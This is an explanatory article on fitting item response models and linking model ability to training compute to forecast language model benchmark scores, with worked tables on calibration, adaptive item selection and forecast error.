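# Item response models that tie ability to training compute to predict benchmark scores

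## What are an item response model and a scaling law, and why combine them?

An item response model is a statistical model of the probability that a particular test taker answers a particular question correctly. It calculates this probability from one number for the test taker's ability and one or more numbers for the question's properties. The method comes from psychology and educational testing. A scaling law is an equation that relates the resources spent on training an AI system to the system's performance. Researchers usually fit it to small training runs and then extend it to larger ones. Together, the two can forecast a language model's test score before anyone has trained the model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) argues that such forecasts are useful because developers can make better decisions about alignment, safety and deployment if they have some sense of a model's capabilities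 before training.

### Benchmarks, items and training compute

Developers compare language models by their scores on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a known way of marking the answers. MMLU, for instance, has about 14,000 multiple-choice items from 57 subjects. The usual score is accuracy, the share of items that a model answers correctly. Accuracy counts every item equally, so two models that each answer 60 of 100 items correctly get the same score even if one solved the twenty hardest items and the other solved none of those. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) identifies this equal treatment as the key difference between accuracy and an ability estimate from an item response model.

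A language model learns to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numerical weights that determine its output, to improve these predictions. Training compute, written C, is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common approximation is C ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies it to a model with 6.9 billion parameters and 3.95 trillion training tokens, which gives 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. A small model trained on a lot of text and a large model trained on much less can have the same C but may perform differently.

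A model family is a set of models of different sizes that share much the same training data and method. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) gives the example of Llama 2, which has versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Families differ widely in how much performance they get from a given amount of compute, which makes it harder to fit them all on one curve.

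### From loss to accuracy

The best-known scaling laws concern loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. The lower the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, the higher the loss. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the source of what researchers call the Chinchilla scaling law, has the form

L = E + A/Pᵃ + B/Tᵇ

where P is the number of parameters and T the number of training tokens. The other five quantities come from fitting the equation to finished training runs. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited text. The other two terms shrink as P and T grow, each by a constant fraction for every tenfold increase. A simpler version uses compute alone. OpenAI fitted one to runs with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and it predicted GPT-4's final loss closely. Such forecasts do not always travel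 so well. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the errors of the Chinchilla law became more dramatic as the compute gap widened between the runs used for fitting and the runs to be predicted.

Accuracy needs a different curve, because it has a ceiling and usually a floor. No model can answer more than 100 per cent of the items, and on multiple-choice questions with four options a model that guesses at random still gets about 25 per cent. A straight line or a power law would eventually run through one limit or the other. The usual remedy is the sigmoid, or logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at x = 0. With a floor γ for guessing, the curve for a benchmark becomes

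score = γ + (1 − γ) σ(u + v log C)

where u sets the position of the rise and v its steepness. The logarithm means that each tenfold increase in compute moves a model the same distance along the horizontal axis.

The floor varies widely between tests. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used 19 groups of reasoning questions with 2 to 19 answer options, so chance accuracy ranged from about 5 to 50 per cent. Fixing both ends of the curve in advance may also be too rigid. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), which measures models with hints of varying strength, again found that a sigmoid fitted accuracy well, but its end points need not be 0 and 1.

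Such a curve is hard to fit from small models. If every small model scores between 24 and 27 per cent on a four-option benchmark, the results show where the curve's floor is but reveal almost nothing about where it starts to rise. Bhagia and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained models of 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and used them to predict the accuracy of models with 7 and 13 billion. Predicting accuracy directly from parameter and token counts gave an average error of more than 30 percentage points. The error fell to about 4 points when they first predicted the loss on each task and then converted it to accuracy with a sigmoid.

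### One curve for all families

Owen (2024) is the standard example of predicting benchmark scores directly from compute. Kearns reports that Owen found a logistic curve in log compute more accurate than the alternatives, including a straight line clipped at 0 and 1. To account for guessing, Owen subtracted the chance score from the observed accuracies and added a fitted offset to the curve.

Owen's curve is distinctive because it needs only a planned model's compute to predict its score, with no earlier model from the same developer. According to *Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024), the best versions of the curve use the same intercept and slope for every model family. Two families therefore get the same prediction at the same compute, even if they turn compute into performance at different rates. Maia Polo and colleagues describe the method as less accurate but more general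 than one that uses family information.

Owen's curve also uses only the total score on each benchmark, so for a given total, the fit is the same whether small models have failed every hard item or begun to solve a few. An item response model takes into account which items each model solved.

### The item response model, step by step

The simplest version has one parameter per item. Write θ for the ability of a language model and z for the difficulty of an item. Then

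probability of a correct answer = σ(θ − z)

The probability of a correct answer depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. When the two are equal, the probability is 50%, and each further unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e, about 2.7. The scale has no natural zero, because adding 5 to every ability and difficulty would leave all the probabilities unchanged.

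This version assumes that all items separate strong from weak models equally sharply. The two-parameter version drops that assumption and gives each item a discrimination d:

probability of a correct answer = σ(d(θ − z))

Now each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by eᵈ. When d is high, models with ability just below the item's difficulty almost always fail, and those just above it almost always succeed. An item with d close to zero hardly distinguishes one model from another.

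For multiple-choice items, the guessing floor γ applies again, this time to each item, so the chance of a correct answer is γ + (1 − γ) σ(d(θ − z)). The table gives this chance for an easy item and three variants of a hard one.

| Ability θ | Easy item (z = −1, d = 1) | Hard item (z = 2, d = 1) | Hard item, steeper (z = 2, d = 2) | Steeper hard item with four options (γ = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
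| −2 | 27% | 2% | under 1% | 25% |
| −1 | 50% | 5% | under 1% | 25% |
| 0 | 73% | 12% | 2% | 26% |
| 1 | 88% | 27% | 12% | 34% |
| 2 | 95% | 50% | 50% | 63% |
| 3 | 98% | 73% | 88% | 91% |

Between abilities of −1 and 0, the chance of answering the easy item correctly rises from 50 to 73 per cent, while the chance in the last column changes by only one point. Weak models therefore differ visibly on easy items but look nearly identical on hard multiple-choice ones. The reverse is true for strong models, whose chance on the easy item rises only three points between abilities of 2 and 3.

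The extra parameters matter more on some benchmarks than on others. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, fitted all three versions to the answers of just over 100 language models on translated tests, and in most cases each added parameter improved the fit. They then picked the most informative half of the items under the two-parameter version and again under the version with guessing. The median overlap between the two selections, where 1 means identical, was 0.92 on open-ended arithmetic problems and 0.59 on multiple-choice questions. This is probably because a model seldom guesses the answer to an open-ended arithmetic problem, so the floor there is close to zero. The difficulty ranking of the items also carried over from one language to another far better than the discrimination ranking did.

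### Joining ability to compute

The combination rests on one further equation, the compute link, θ = α + β log C. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, observed that estimated ability rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute on the ten benchmarks they studied, when they held the mix of training data fixed. Putting the link into the two-parameter model and averaging over the N items of a benchmark gives

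predicted score = (1/N) Σ σ(d(α + β log C − z))

where each item in the sum has its own d and z. For multiple-choice accuracy, each term can carry a guessing floor as before.

Owen's curve is the special case in which all items have the same difficulty and discrimination. Every term in the sum is then identical, so the average reduces to σ(u + v log C), with v = dβ and u = d(α − z). Kearns makes the same connection by assuming that questions within a group are equally difficult and replacing ability in the item response model with the logarithm of model size.

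Real benchmarks mix easy and hard items, which changes the shape of the overall score curve. For example, a benchmark made of just the easy item and the first hard item from the table has an average score of 50 per cent at an ability of 0.5, but its curve there is only about 60 per cent as steep as a single item's. At an ability of 3 its average score is 86 per cent, whereas a single logistic curve with d = 1 and the same midpoint would give 92 per cent. A benchmark with many very easy items, many very hard ones and few in between would have a plateau halfway up its curve, which no single S-curve can fit.

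The other advantage is that the parameters are shared. A table with a separate success probability for each pairing of M language models and N items has M × N entries, while the one-parameter model needs only M abilities and N difficulties. For 100 language models and 1,000 items, that means 1,100 numbers instead of 100,000, or 2,100 if each item also has a discrimination. The data of Truong and colleagues covered 6,612 checkpoints (saved states of language models during training) and 37,682 questions, or about 249 million pairings.

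A single curve per benchmark has only two or three parameters, fewer than an item response model, so parameter count alone would be a poor reason to prefer the more elaborate method. A better reason is that an item response model shares difficulty estimates across models and ability estimates across items. Because an item's difficulty is the same for all models, a few dozen answers can be enough to place a new model on the ability scale. Progress on easy items can also inform a forecast for hard ones on which small models are still at chance, since a model's ability is the same for all items. Truong and colleagues tested this with two sets of school science questions, ARC Easy and ARC Challenge. They estimated ability from ARC Easy alone and used it to predict how scores on ARC Challenge would rise with compute.

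Using a single ability per model for all questions is a strong assumption. The item response model cannot represent one model family that does well on algebra and poorly on history alongside another that does the reverse. The method also needs answers from existing models to estimate the item parameters, so it cannot forecast scores on a benchmark that no model has attempted.

### An early forerunner: GPT-4 and coding problems

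OpenAI had used part of this idea three years before Truong and colleagues. In addition to forecasting GPT-4's loss, it forecast the model's results on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It excluded the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. It then predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate, which is the share of a model's attempts that solve a problem. The negative of this average followed an approximate power law in training compute, aC⁻ᵏ. OpenAI registered the predictions before GPT-4's training ended.

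The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and this was the only group for which OpenAI published a graph. OpenAI wrote that the forecasts for the other five groups were almost as accurate, the main exception being the easiest problems, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

The groups served as a coarse measure of difficulty based on existing models' results, as in an item response model. But OpenAI had no common ability scale to connect the groups. Leaving out the hardest problems also made the test easier to pass, because small models' pass rates on those problems are too low to measure.

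OpenAI gave no reason for the miss on the easiest group, but the shape of the curve may have contributed. As compute grows, aC⁻ᵏ shrinks towards zero and the predicted pass rate approaches 100 per cent, so on easy problems any large error must be an overestimate. The one- and two-parameter models also predict a chance of success that approaches 100 per cent as ability grows. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by adding a fourth parameter, which sets an upper limit on the chance that even a very able model answers an item correctly.

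When β and d are both positive, the combined formula can only rise with compute, so it cannot fit items on which larger models do worse, even with an upper limit. OpenAI noted that performance on an individual HumanEval problem occasionally falls with scale, and that accuracy on a separate task, Hindsight Neglect, fell as models grew until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

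## How are difficulty and discrimination estimated from existing models?

Researchers infer each item's difficulty and discrimination from the answers of existing language models, a step called calibration. This is awkward because the models' abilities are also unknown and have to be estimated from the same answers. A low score may mean that the models are weak or that the items are hard.

### The response matrix

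The response matrix has one row per language model and one column per item. In the simplest case, each cell holds 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A cell can also hold a fraction, such as the share of attempts that succeeded, or be empty if nobody ran the model on that item. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025), a Stanford textbook, treats this matrix as the common form of all AI evaluation results.

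Gaps in the matrix are seldom random. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, a matrix of 72 models and 1,055 problems is 88.8 per cent full because older models were tested on earlier, smaller sets of problems. Their average accuracy is therefore not directly comparable with that of newer models. An item response model ignores the empty cells and uses the difficulty of the remaining items to adjust for which ones each model was given. Researchers can increasingly build such matrices from public data. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes a shared repository of item-level results and uses it to fit an item response model to three otherwise incompatible datasets.

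### Finding the numbers that fit

Write p for the probability of a correct answer, σ(d(θ − z)), and Y for the answer in a given cell. The probability of what actually happened is p if Y = 1 and 1 − p if Y = 0. Multiplying these probabilities over all the cells gives the likelihood, and maximum likelihood estimation looks for the abilities and item parameters that make it as large as possible. Software usually minimises the negative logarithm instead, which statisticians call the Bernoulli loss:

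loss = −Σ [Y log p + (1 − Y) log(1 − p)]

The multiplication is valid only under local independence, the assumption that answers are independent given ability and the item parameters.

In the one-parameter version, the software can start every ability and difficulty at zero and then correct them in small steps. For each model, it adds up Y − p over the items. If the total is positive, the model did better than predicted, so the software raises its ability. If an item's total over the models is positive, the item was easier than predicted, so the software lowers its difficulty. The corrections stop when the predicted number of correct answers matches the actual number for every model and every item.

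In the one-parameter version, two models that answer the same items and get the same number right get the same ability estimate, whichever items they solved. In the two-parameter version, each correct answer counts in proportion to the item's discrimination, so solving an item with d = 2 counts twice as much as solving one with d = 1. *Position* (2025), which argues that AI evaluations need an explicit theory of capability, warns that two models with equal accuracy can therefore get different ability estimates, and that readers may misinterpret the difference.

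### Joint, marginal and Bayesian fitting

The procedure above, joint maximum likelihood, estimates all the abilities and item parameters at once. Errors in the estimated abilities distort the estimated difficulties, and adding more models does not fix this because each new model adds another unknown ability.

On a test of two items, the distortion doubles the estimated gap in difficulty, however many models are tested. Suppose the true difficulties are 1 apart. Among the models that solve exactly one item, σ(1), or 73 per cent, solve the easier one. The fit gives these models an ability halfway between the two estimated difficulties, so it predicts that a share σ(gap/2) of them solve the easier item. That matches 73 per cent only if the estimated gap is 2.

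The distortion shrinks as the test gets longer, and Truong and Koyejo consider it small in practice above about 100 items. Paquin and Jain (2026) rejected joint estimation because of this distortion when they calibrated MMLU in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, but it would have been minor with 14,042 items.

Marginal maximum likelihood avoids the problem by assuming that the abilities come from a population, usually a normal distribution. It averages the likelihood of each model's responses over that population, so it only has to estimate the item parameters. The usual algorithm alternates between working out how plausible each ability is for each model, given the current difficulties, and adjusting the difficulties until the expected number of correct answers to each item matches the actual number.

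Bayesian fitting also gives the item parameters a prior, a distribution of plausible values chosen before seeing the answers. Some researchers report only the most probable set of values. Others use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws thousands of plausible sets, to estimate the uncertainty in each parameter as well. Variational inference approximates the same result faster.

No estimation method suits every matrix of model responses. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four estimation tools in 18,000 simulated conditions modelled on six benchmarks. The classical tools could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable item estimates and rankings when there were few models or when the models' abilities were far from normally distributed.

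In an extreme case, Zhou and colleagues used a neural network to estimate four parameters for each of 41,871 items from only 12 models, so they had at most three right-or-wrong answers per item parameter. The network predicted 80 per cent of held-out answers correctly, compared with 72 per cent for maximum likelihood. When they refitted it to random subsets of the items, the new item parameters had correlations of 0.74 to 0.95 with the original ones. However, every refit used the same 12 models, so this check does not show whether 12 other models would have produced similar difficulties.

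### Pinning the scale

The ability scale has no natural zero, and in the two-parameter version it has no natural unit either. Replacing each ability θ with (θ − m)/s, each difficulty z with (z − m)/s and each discrimination d with s × d leaves the product d(θ − z) unchanged for any m and any positive s, so no amount of data can distinguish the two sets of values. For example, a model with θ = 2 has the same chance of success on an item with z = 1 and d = 1 as a model with θ = 1 has on an item with z = 0.5 and d = 2.

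Researchers fix the ability scale by convention. They may set the average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, choose reference values for particular items, or use priors centred on zero. Under the first convention, a model with an ability of 2 is two standard deviations above the average model in the calibration population, so the number depends on which models that population contains.

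Comparing raw values across calibrations can be misleading, as two calibrations that both included MMLU show. Zhou and colleagues found that the hardest items rarely exceeded a difficulty of 1, while the best models had abilities well above 3. Paquin and Jain found difficulties as high as 7.1 and a maximum ability of 3.1. The two calibrations used different models, priors and numbers of item parameters. The slope β that relates ability to compute depends on the same arbitrary scale, since halving every ability also halves β.

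### Items that no model solves

Even when the scale is fixed, an item that every model gets wrong has no finite difficulty estimate. Suppose three models with abilities of −1, 0 and 1 all fail an item with discrimination d = 1. The probability of three failures is 61 per cent if the item's difficulty is 2, 93 per cent if it is 4, and 99 per cent if it is 6. The likelihood keeps rising with difficulty, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite. Similarly, the estimated difficulty is minus infinity for an item that every model solves, and the estimated ability is infinite for a model that answers every item correctly.

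A prior makes the difficulty estimate finite, but the estimate then depends heavily on the prior. In this example, a normal prior centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1 gives a most probable difficulty of about 0.9, slightly below the ability of the best model that failed the item. With a standard deviation of 2 and the same three answers, the most probable difficulty is about 1.9.

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* notes that unsolved items on real benchmarks all effectively get the same maximum difficulty, so the calibration cannot distinguish an item just beyond today's best model from one that is far harder. Researchers sometimes leave such items out. In an experiment with repeated sampling, Truong and colleagues dropped questions with extremely low pass rates, much as OpenAI had done in its GPT-4 forecast.

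The discrimination estimate can also grow without limit. If every model above a certain ability solves an item and every model below it fails, a steeper curve always fits better. This pattern often occurs by chance when there are few models.

At the other extreme, an item with almost no discrimination has no meaningful difficulty. Suppose models of all abilities guess on a four-option item and get it right 25 per cent of the time. A two-parameter model without a guessing floor can match this only with a nearly flat curve on which d(θ − z) is about −1.1. The difficulty z is then about 5.5 units above the average model's ability if d = 0.2, and 11 units above if d = 0.1. Some of the extreme difficulties that Paquin and Jain found may have arisen this way, since their main calibration had no guessing floor.

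Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, ran into the same problem on a large scale when they calibrated MMLU. The estimated discrimination was exactly zero for 3,697 of the 14,042 items, including 121 of the 270 in high school mathematics, which left the difficulty of those items undefined. Their method ruled out negative values, so any item on which stronger models did worse would also have ended up at zero.

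### Which items are worth asking?

Once the item parameters are known, a new model does not have to answer the whole benchmark, because some items are much more informative about its ability than others. The standard measure is item information, d²p(1 − p), where d is the item's discrimination and p is the model's probability of answering correctly. Since p(1 − p) peaks at 0.25 when p is one half, an item is most informative about models whose ability is close to its difficulty. Doubling an item's discrimination quadruples its peak information.

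With a guessing floor γ, the information becomes d² × ((p − γ)/(1 − γ))² × (1 − p)/p, where p now includes the chance of a lucky guess. The table gives the information from the four items used earlier to illustrate the response curves.

| Ability θ | Easy item (z = −1, d = 1) | Hard item (z = 2, d = 1) | Hard item, steeper (z = 2, d = 2) | Steeper hard item with four options (γ = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
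| −1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.07 | under 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Information adds up over items, and the standard error of an ability estimate is approximately 1 divided by the square root of the total information, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains. Estimating an ability of 2 with a standard error of 0.3 requires a total of about 11. That takes 12 items like the steeper hard one without guessing, 45 like the ordinary hard one, or nearly 250 like the easy one.

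Adaptive testing uses item information to choose which items to give a new model. It starts with a guess at the model's ability, usually the average, and gives the item that is most informative at that level. After each answer, it updates the ability estimate, holding the item parameters fixed, and picks the most informative remaining item. The next item tends to be easier after a wrong answer and harder after a correct one. The test ends after a set number of items or when the standard error of the ability estimate is small enough.

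The method is less useful when the items are similar in difficulty. Truong and colleagues found that the standard deviation of item difficulty was 0.19 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, compared with 0.55 on ARC Challenge.

### A test on models in training

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues tested adaptive selection in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. They calibrated six benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, on 102 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of results for openly available models. They used MCMC to fit a separate two-parameter item response model to each benchmark. In early trials, estimating a single ability across all six benchmarks gave worse results, as did estimating several abilities per language model.

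Hofmann and colleagues then evaluated between 61 and 94 checkpoints from each of six training runs, whose final models had 2.8 to 65 billion parameters. The calibration population excluded these six models and their close relatives. To measure validity, they ranked the models on one benchmark and compared the ranks with those on another benchmark for the same capability. They also measured how erratically the estimates changed between consecutive checkpoints.

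The table compares three approaches: accuracy on randomly chosen items, ability estimated from randomly chosen items, and ability estimated from adaptively chosen items. Lower numbers are better in every column.

| Method | Rank distance, 10 items | Rank distance, 100 items | Rank distance, 500 items | Variation, 10 items | Variation, 100 items | Variation, 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
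| Random items, accuracy | 20.0 | 16.9 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| Random items, ability | 14.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive items, ability | 10.1 | 8.7 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

Most of the improvement in rank distance comes from replacing accuracy with ability, while the drop in variation comes mainly from adaptive selection. With 500 random items, ability estimates fluctuated slightly more than accuracy did. The advantage in rank distance also nearly disappears at 500 items, so the method is most useful when researchers can run only a few dozen questions.

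Adaptive selection also picked fewer mislabelled questions. Random sets of 100 MMLU items contained 0.75 mislabelled items on average, and adaptive sets contained 0.01. Strong and weak models do about equally well on an item with a wrong answer key, so its discrimination is low and the algorithm rarely picks it. The number of items needed to reach a given precision also changed during training. For one model on HellaSwag, it rose from about 20 at the start to more than 80 midway through.

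*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports a similar reduction in the number of questions needed for eight safety benchmarks. After calibration on 192 models, 1 to 3 per cent of the more than 5,000 questions were enough to predict a model's performance on the full set.

### Probabilities instead of right and wrong

Researchers can score a language model's performance on an item more finely than right or wrong. On a multiple-choice item, they can often measure the probability the model gives to the correct option. On other tasks, they can run the model many times and record the pass rate. If one model gives the correct option a probability of 0.45 and another gives it 0.05, both may get the item wrong, but the first was much closer.

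Pass rates also help estimate the difficulty of some items that look unsolvable. If a model solves a problem in 5 of 2,500 attempts, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but the pass rate of 0.2 per cent puts the item's difficulty about 6.2 units above the model's ability when d = 1. An item with no successes in 2,500 attempts has no finite estimate.

Truong and colleagues built Beta-IRT for scores that are fractions between 0 and 1. It keeps the usual curve σ(d(θ − z)) for the expected probability but replaces the Bernoulli loss with one for a Beta distribution, which describes such fractions. They tested it on simulated answers to 100 items, with true abilities and difficulties drawn from a standard normal distribution. In the one-parameter version, two models were enough to recover the difficulties with a typical error below 0.05 and a correlation above 0.999. Comparable accuracy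 with right-or-wrong answers required at least 64 models.

This result was almost inevitable because the simulated probabilities were the true ones plus random noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01. In the one-parameter model, the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p) equals θ − z exactly, so the differences between all the difficulties could be calculated from a single model's probabilities if those were perfect. Noise of 0.01 around a probability of one half shifts the log odds by about 0.04, and averaging over two models reduces this to 0.03. Right-or-wrong answers from two models, by contrast, can sort the 100 items into only three groups, according to whether neither, one or both models solved them.

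Reducing the noise in pass rates also requires more attempts. To measure a pass rate near one half with a standard error of 0.01, a model needs about 2,500 attempts per item. Two models would then make 5,000 attempts at each item, while 64 models giving one answer each would make 64. Using only two models therefore saves computation with token probabilities, which a single run can provide, but not with pass rates at this precision.

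The two-parameter results were much weaker. The error stayed below 0.7 for every number of models, on a scale where the true difficulties had a standard deviation of 1. With two models and 100 items, there are 200 probabilities and, once the scale is fixed, 200 free parameters, so the equation can fit almost any data and a good fit is not evidence that it is correct. For real pass rates, Truong and colleagues calibrated on eight models and used the one-parameter version for their main results, because the two-parameter version typically needs more models.

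### A single loss for both kinds of answer

Takayama and Shimizu use a simpler method, which keeps the Bernoulli loss and lets Y be any number from 0 to 1. This assumes that the expected response follows the curve, but nothing else about the response's distribution. One calibration can then include both models with token probabilities and models with only right-or-wrong records. The second group includes many commercial models and models that reason at length before answering, because a direct probability of the correct option is often unavailable for them.

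Their simulation used noisier probabilities, with a standard deviation of 0.11 around a true value of one half, eleven times that of Truong and colleagues. Probabilities were still more useful than right-or-wrong answers, but the advantage was far smaller. Adding 50 models with probabilities to an initial 100 with right-or-wrong answers gave slightly more precise item parameters than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong answers. Beyond 100 models, the error was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of models for both kinds of data, so halving it took about four times as many models.

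When Takayama and Shimizu added right-or-wrong answers to a set of probabilities from 100 models, the errors at first increased. The method gives every observation equal weight, so the noisy answers diluted the more precise probabilities.

The probability a model assigns to the correct option does not always measure the same thing as whether it answers correctly. A model that assigns 40 per cent to the right option and 20 per cent to each of three wrong ones will always answer correctly if it picks its top choice. Takayama and Shimizu had both probabilities and right-or-wrong answers for 22 models on MMLU, and the right-or-wrong answers tended to give higher ability estimates. The gap in average scores narrowed considerably when they converted the probabilities into top choices. Calibrating difficulties on one kind of data and applying them to the other may therefore make a change of measure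 look like a change of ability.

### How many models are enough?

The number of models needed depends on the estimation method, the kind of answer and how different the models are. Truong and colleagues note that even 100 test takers are typically too few in human testing. Researchers can recruit more people for those tests, but the number of language models is limited, and many are closely related.

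Paquin and Jain calibrated MMLU on 1,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. These included 869 distinct checkpoints and only 50 combinations of base family and size. When they randomly split the 1,000 models in half and calibrated each half separately, the two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.992, which is strong evidence that the estimates are stable within this population. But a random split puts related models in both halves, so the correlation does not show that the same items would be hard for an unrelated family.

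Related models violate local independence because their general ability does not explain all the mistakes they share. For example, two versions of one base model may both miss an item because the same fact was absent from their training data. The calibration then counts that one gap in knowledge as two independent pieces of evidence that the item is difficult.

Even weak correlations between models' errors can cancel out the benefit of a large sample. If the errors of every pair of models have correlation r, an average over n models is equivalent to an average over n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. If r is 0.1, 100 models are equivalent to about nine independent models, and 1,000 are equivalent to about ten. Real correlations vary between pairs of models, but the formula shows why another thousand variants of the same few families would add little.

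Token probabilities and repeated sampling reduce the random noise in one model's answers but leave its particular strengths and weaknesses in place, so they do not solve this problem. Both simulations generated data with independent noise from the same kind of curve they then fitted, so neither included such strengths and weaknesses. Real data contain them. On MMLU's government and politics questions, Takayama and Shimizu found that models with similar average probabilities fell into separate bands of estimated ability, one consisting mostly of models derived from Mistral.

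A stricter check would calibrate the items without any models from one family, then test how well the fixed difficulties predict that family's answers. Hofmann and colleagues did part of this by excluding relatives of their test models. Such a check still covers only existing families, and forecasting also requires the difficulties to hold for stronger models that nobody has built.

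## How does training compute become a predicted score for a model not yet built?

Once researchers have calibrated the items, they can forecast an unbuilt model's score from its planned training compute. In a two-stage fit, they estimate the abilities of smaller models and then fit a line relating ability to compute. In a joint fit, they include compute in the item response model itself, so they estimate the item parameters and the line together.

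### The two-stage fit

In practice, the two-stage fit involves five steps:

1. Calibrate the items on existing models to get each item's discrimination d and difficulty z.
2. Hold d and z fixed, and estimate the ability θ of each smaller model that will anchor the forecast.
3. Fit the compute link θ = α + β log C to those abilities by least squares.
4. Put the planned compute into the link to get a predicted ability.
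5. Calculate σ(d(θ − z)) for each item at that ability, and average the results over the benchmark.

The models in step 2 can differ from those in step 1. This is useful because d and z describe the benchmark, while α and β describe a way of training. A developer can calibrate the items on other people's models and then fit the line to a few small models trained on its own data. Some methods also give each model family its own intercept.

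Truong and colleagues used only finished models in step 3. Towards the end of a run, developers usually lower the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. A checkpoint from the middle of a long run was saved before this happened, so it may be weaker than a finished model with the same compute.

In an earlier draft, Truong and colleagues included intermediate checkpoints and warned that this could make the compute figures inaccurate. They also fitted a flexible curve, using kernel ridge regression, instead of a straight line. A flexible curve can fill the gaps between checkpoints well, but it provides little basis for a forecast beyond the largest one, whereas a straight line can be extended if its slope stays constant.

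### A benchmark with five items

Suppose a benchmark has five open-ended items, so we can ignore guessing, and the compute link is θ = log₁₀ C − 21, where θ is ability and C is training compute in FLOP. A model trained with 10²¹ FLOP then has an ability of 0, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 1. The table gives the chance of a correct answer to each item.

| Item | 10²⁰ FLOP (θ = −1) | 10²¹ FLOP (θ = 0) | 10²² FLOP (θ = 1) | 10²³ FLOP (θ = 2) | 10²⁴ FLOP (θ = 3) |
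|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 1, z = −1 | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% |
| d = 1, z = 0 | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| d = 1.5, z = 1 | 5% | 18% | 50% | 82% | 95% |
| d = 1.5, z = 2 | 1% | 5% | 18% | 50% | 82% |
| d = 2, z = 3 | under 1% | under 1% | 2% | 12% | 50% |
| Predicted score | 17% | 29% | 46% | 65% | 84% |

If the largest existing model used 10²² FLOP, the predicted score rises 38 points, from 46 per cent for that model to 84 per cent for one trained with 10²⁴. The two hardest items account for 22 of those points, although the largest model has only an 18 per cent chance of answering one correctly and a 2 per cent chance of answering the other. The forecast therefore depends most on the items about which existing models provide the least information.

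The next table shows what happens if one number in the fit is wrong. In the second row, the slope is 0.8 instead of 1, and the line still passes through an ability of 0 at 10²¹ FLOP. In the third row, the hardest item has a difficulty of 4 instead of 3.

| Version | 10²⁰ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17% | 29% | 46% | 84% |
| Slope of 0.8 | 19% | 29% | 43% | 73% |
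| Hardest item at z = 4 | 17% | 29% | 46% | 76% |

The lower slope changes the small models' scores by 2 or 3 points and the forecast by 11. A careful developer might notice the change in the small models' scores on a long benchmark. The change to the hardest item lowers the forecast by 8 points but the score at 10²² FLOP by only 0.3, so it would be far more difficult to detect.

### How errors reach the forecast

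The abilities of the small models are only estimates, and they do not lie exactly on a line. If their deviations from it have a standard deviation of s, the standard error of the predicted ability is

s √(1/n + (x* − x̄)² / Σ(x − x̄)²)

where n is the number of small models, x is log₁₀ C for each of them, x̄ is the average of x, and x* is log₁₀ C for the planned model. The error grows as the planned model gets further from the small ones.

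Suppose the example has one model each at 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP, with s = 0.3. The standard error is 0.27 at 10²² FLOP and 0.66 at 10²⁴ FLOP. One standard error either side of the 84 per cent forecast gives a range of 72 to 93 per cent. Training four models at each size instead of one would halve the error at 10²⁴ FLOP to 0.33.

Part of s is measurement error, which shrinks if the small models answer more questions. The rest is real departure from the line, which more questions cannot remove. The planned model will also depart from the line, and if all of s is real departure, accounting for this raises the standard error at 10²⁴ FLOP from 0.66 to 0.72. Luck on individual items would move the score by about 14 points on the five items, but by only 1 point on 1,000 items with the same mix.

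Errors in the item parameters affect all the models together. Overestimating every item's difficulty by the same amount is harmless, since the scale has no natural zero. Misjudging hard items relative to easy ones distorts the prediction, because the easy items largely determine the small models' estimated abilities, while the hard items determine how much of the benchmark remains for the large model to solve.

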